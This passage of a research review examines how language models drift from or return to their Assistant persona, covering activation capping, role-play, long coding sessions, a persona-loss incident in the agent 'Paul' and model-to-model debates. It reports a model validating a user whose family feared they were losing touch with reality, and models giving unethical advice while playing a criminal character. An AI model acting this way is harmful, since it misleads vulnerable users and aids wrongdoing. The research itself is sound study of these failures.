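With a floor of 1, a reply at −2 would move up by 3, and a reply at 2 would not change. The best settings cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers didn't measure how well a capped model plays a harmless character. A floor high enough to limit the extremist character to boycotts might also stop a model from playing Moriarty as a criminal.

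### Leaving the Assistant and returning to it

Lu and colleagues found that models leave the Assistant persona in some conversations, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing characters such as Michael Scott gradually return to it. These findings are compatible because the models started in different personas and their users wanted different things.

Lu and colleagues assigned the models no role and had another model play the user, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them on whether an AI could be conscious. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

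The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. It moved away after emotional confessions and requests for a particular authorial voice, such as one to make a text "rougher, more ironic".

In one conversation, a prompt had Qwen play a broker who deals in inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant. Asking about the broker's background moved it further. When the user asked how a hobby trader should do research, it moved back, and after several such questions it had returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused about half the time to help with a fake passport, although it had readily given unethical advice earlier.

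The table puts these results beside those on assigned characters.

| Starting point | What the user wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Help with code or writing | Stays near the Assistant |
| Assistant | Emotional support, or talk about AI consciousness | Moves away |
| Criminal broker | Practical explanations | Returns to the Assistant |
| Michael Scott and others | Ordinary help | Fades towards the default traits |
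| Michael Scott and others | An interview | Fades too, but more slowly |

One explanation for most of this is that each message suits a certain kind of speaker, and the model shifts towards that speaker from whatever role it is playing. A request for a shortbread recipe suits an assistant, so a model already speaking as an assistant stays in that role, while one playing Michael Scott drifts out of character.

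The account doesn't explain the last row, since questions about Michael Scott's life call for answers in his voice. It also doesn't easily explain why Holmes lost his character over 60 turns and answered a question about loneliness like a counsellor. Earlier messages probably matter as well. Lu and colleagues' prediction from the latest message doesn't rule this out, because what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured traits, not activations, so nobody has yet shown that their characters were moving along the same axis.

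If the latest message does matter this much, a user who politely asks a model to improve an imitation could lose some of the voice, though nobody has tested this. A request for Hemingway's voice should move a model away from the Assistant, but "can we be more concrete?" is the kind of editing request that kept models close to it.

Very long coding sessions can also make a model's answers less assistant-like. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the state of real sessions at various points and asked the copies personal questions. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no favourite programming language. After a session with 1,242 user turns, it named Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like answers, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after real coding work than after meaningless filler of the same length.

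This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models stayed near the Assistant while coding. But Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself, and they scored a plain preference for Python as a loss of the persona, though many people would call that a more natural assistant. The drop also appeared early instead of growing steadily, and one short exchange reminding the model how to answer reversed it in nearly all the models measured.

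### An agent that stopped being Paul

An assigned character can also disappear because of a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 that ran continuously and chatted with its user on Discord. When the user sent an ordinary greeting in February 2026, the agent answered as though Paul were somebody else and said it couldn't send messages on Discord.

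The agent had been receiving automated messages, called heartbeats, with instructions to check for new tasks. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these had gradually caused the model to lose the character. But none of 46 tests reproduced the failure as long as Paul's description remained in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The software had been supplying the description only on the first turn. After that, the model could still read the conversation in which it had been Paul, but it no longer had instructions to be Paul.

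When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault and sent between one and 15 heartbeats, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, and one heartbeat was enough to cause a failure. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was supplied on every turn, and in another test all ten sessions recovered when the description was restored. A lively exchange with a person could also sustain Paul, since none of 20 sessions visibly broke down after one.

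Agents could converse normally without identifying as Paul. In the original incident, the agent seemed to become Paul again after the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate". The same objection restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. In another test, where the user's greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents replied normally but said they were Claude when asked.

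So a model can use a character's history in conversation without speaking as that character. In a chat with Holmes, the model might still mention Watson and Baker Street after it had stopped playing him. Fraile Navarro calls this reversion to a latent identity and connects it with Lu and colleagues' axis.

The experiment can't show how much of the reversion comes from the Assistant that Anthropic trained. The faulty sessions still contained about 27,000 characters of system prompt from the coding software that ran the agent, and those instructions may have suggested an identity. The study also covers only one model, and a heartbeat gives the agent little opportunity to express Paul's character. Still, all 17 agents with the full description mentioned the underlying model as well as Paul, which looks more like an Assistant acting a part than a complete change of character.

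### Where long conversations settle

If the Assistant pulls on other roles, we might expect two models left to talk to each other to settle into its manner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They compared embeddings of the replies after removing the part due to the topic.

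When both debaters were copies of the same model, they settled into a manner typical of that model. Replies by different models started out similar and then diverged. This also happened when the debaters had no assigned sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 disagreed the most. Models therefore don't all share a single Assistant, even if the main axis is similar. nostalgebraist wrote in April 2026 that assistant personas seemed to be getting less coherent.

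A partner could draw a model out of its usual manner. Suppose one model ends at 0 on a scale when it debates itself and another ends at 10. If the first ends at 3 when they debate each other, it has moved 0.3 of the way towards its partner. On average, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, moved 0.67. Partners of Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation.

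Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral opinions whichever side they were assigned, whereas Grok kept a strong position. Arguing for one side is a very limited role, but the result suggests that some models are better than others at sustaining a disagreement.

Ko and Geiping also describe an observation Anthropic published in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and finally to little more than symbols. A simple pull towards the helpful professional would not produce this pattern. The pattern is closer to the mystical manner that steering produced at the far end of the axis, and it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that philosophical talk leads models away from the Assistant.

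### What would count against the view

The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o that beat trained writers are a counterexample, since the Assistant's character didn't prevent them from learning another voice. Marks and colleagues could reply that fine-tuning selects a new character, just as post-training selected the Assistant. That may be true, but their theory would then explain both generic and good imitations, so it also has to predict when each will occur.

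Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an open-weight model on Junot Díaz's books and measuring where its activations fall on the axis as it imitates him. If good imitations lay at the Assistant's end, the axis would have little to do with voice.

Poor imitation may instead result from a lack of information. Both fine-tuning and a full profile give the model more information about the person it is imitating, which may be enough to explain why they help. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the profile the same, push the model slightly away from the Assistant, and see whether readers find its Holmes more faithful. Lu and colleagues scored only whether the model claimed a new identity, which doesn't show how faithful the imitation is.

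The Assistant's particular values must affect how hard a role is to play, in addition to the role's distance from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so if only distance mattered, the two would be equally hard to play. But Jun and colleagues found that immoral characters are harder to play than moral ones, and that the portrayal of motives worsens more than the portrayal of temperament.

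The axis may also explain less about style than about behaviour. Together, all the directions that distinguished the roles accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and syntax. A pull towards the Assistant could plausibly make Holmes kinder and more cautious, but it less obviously explains why GPT-4o repeated plain words less often than Hemingway did.
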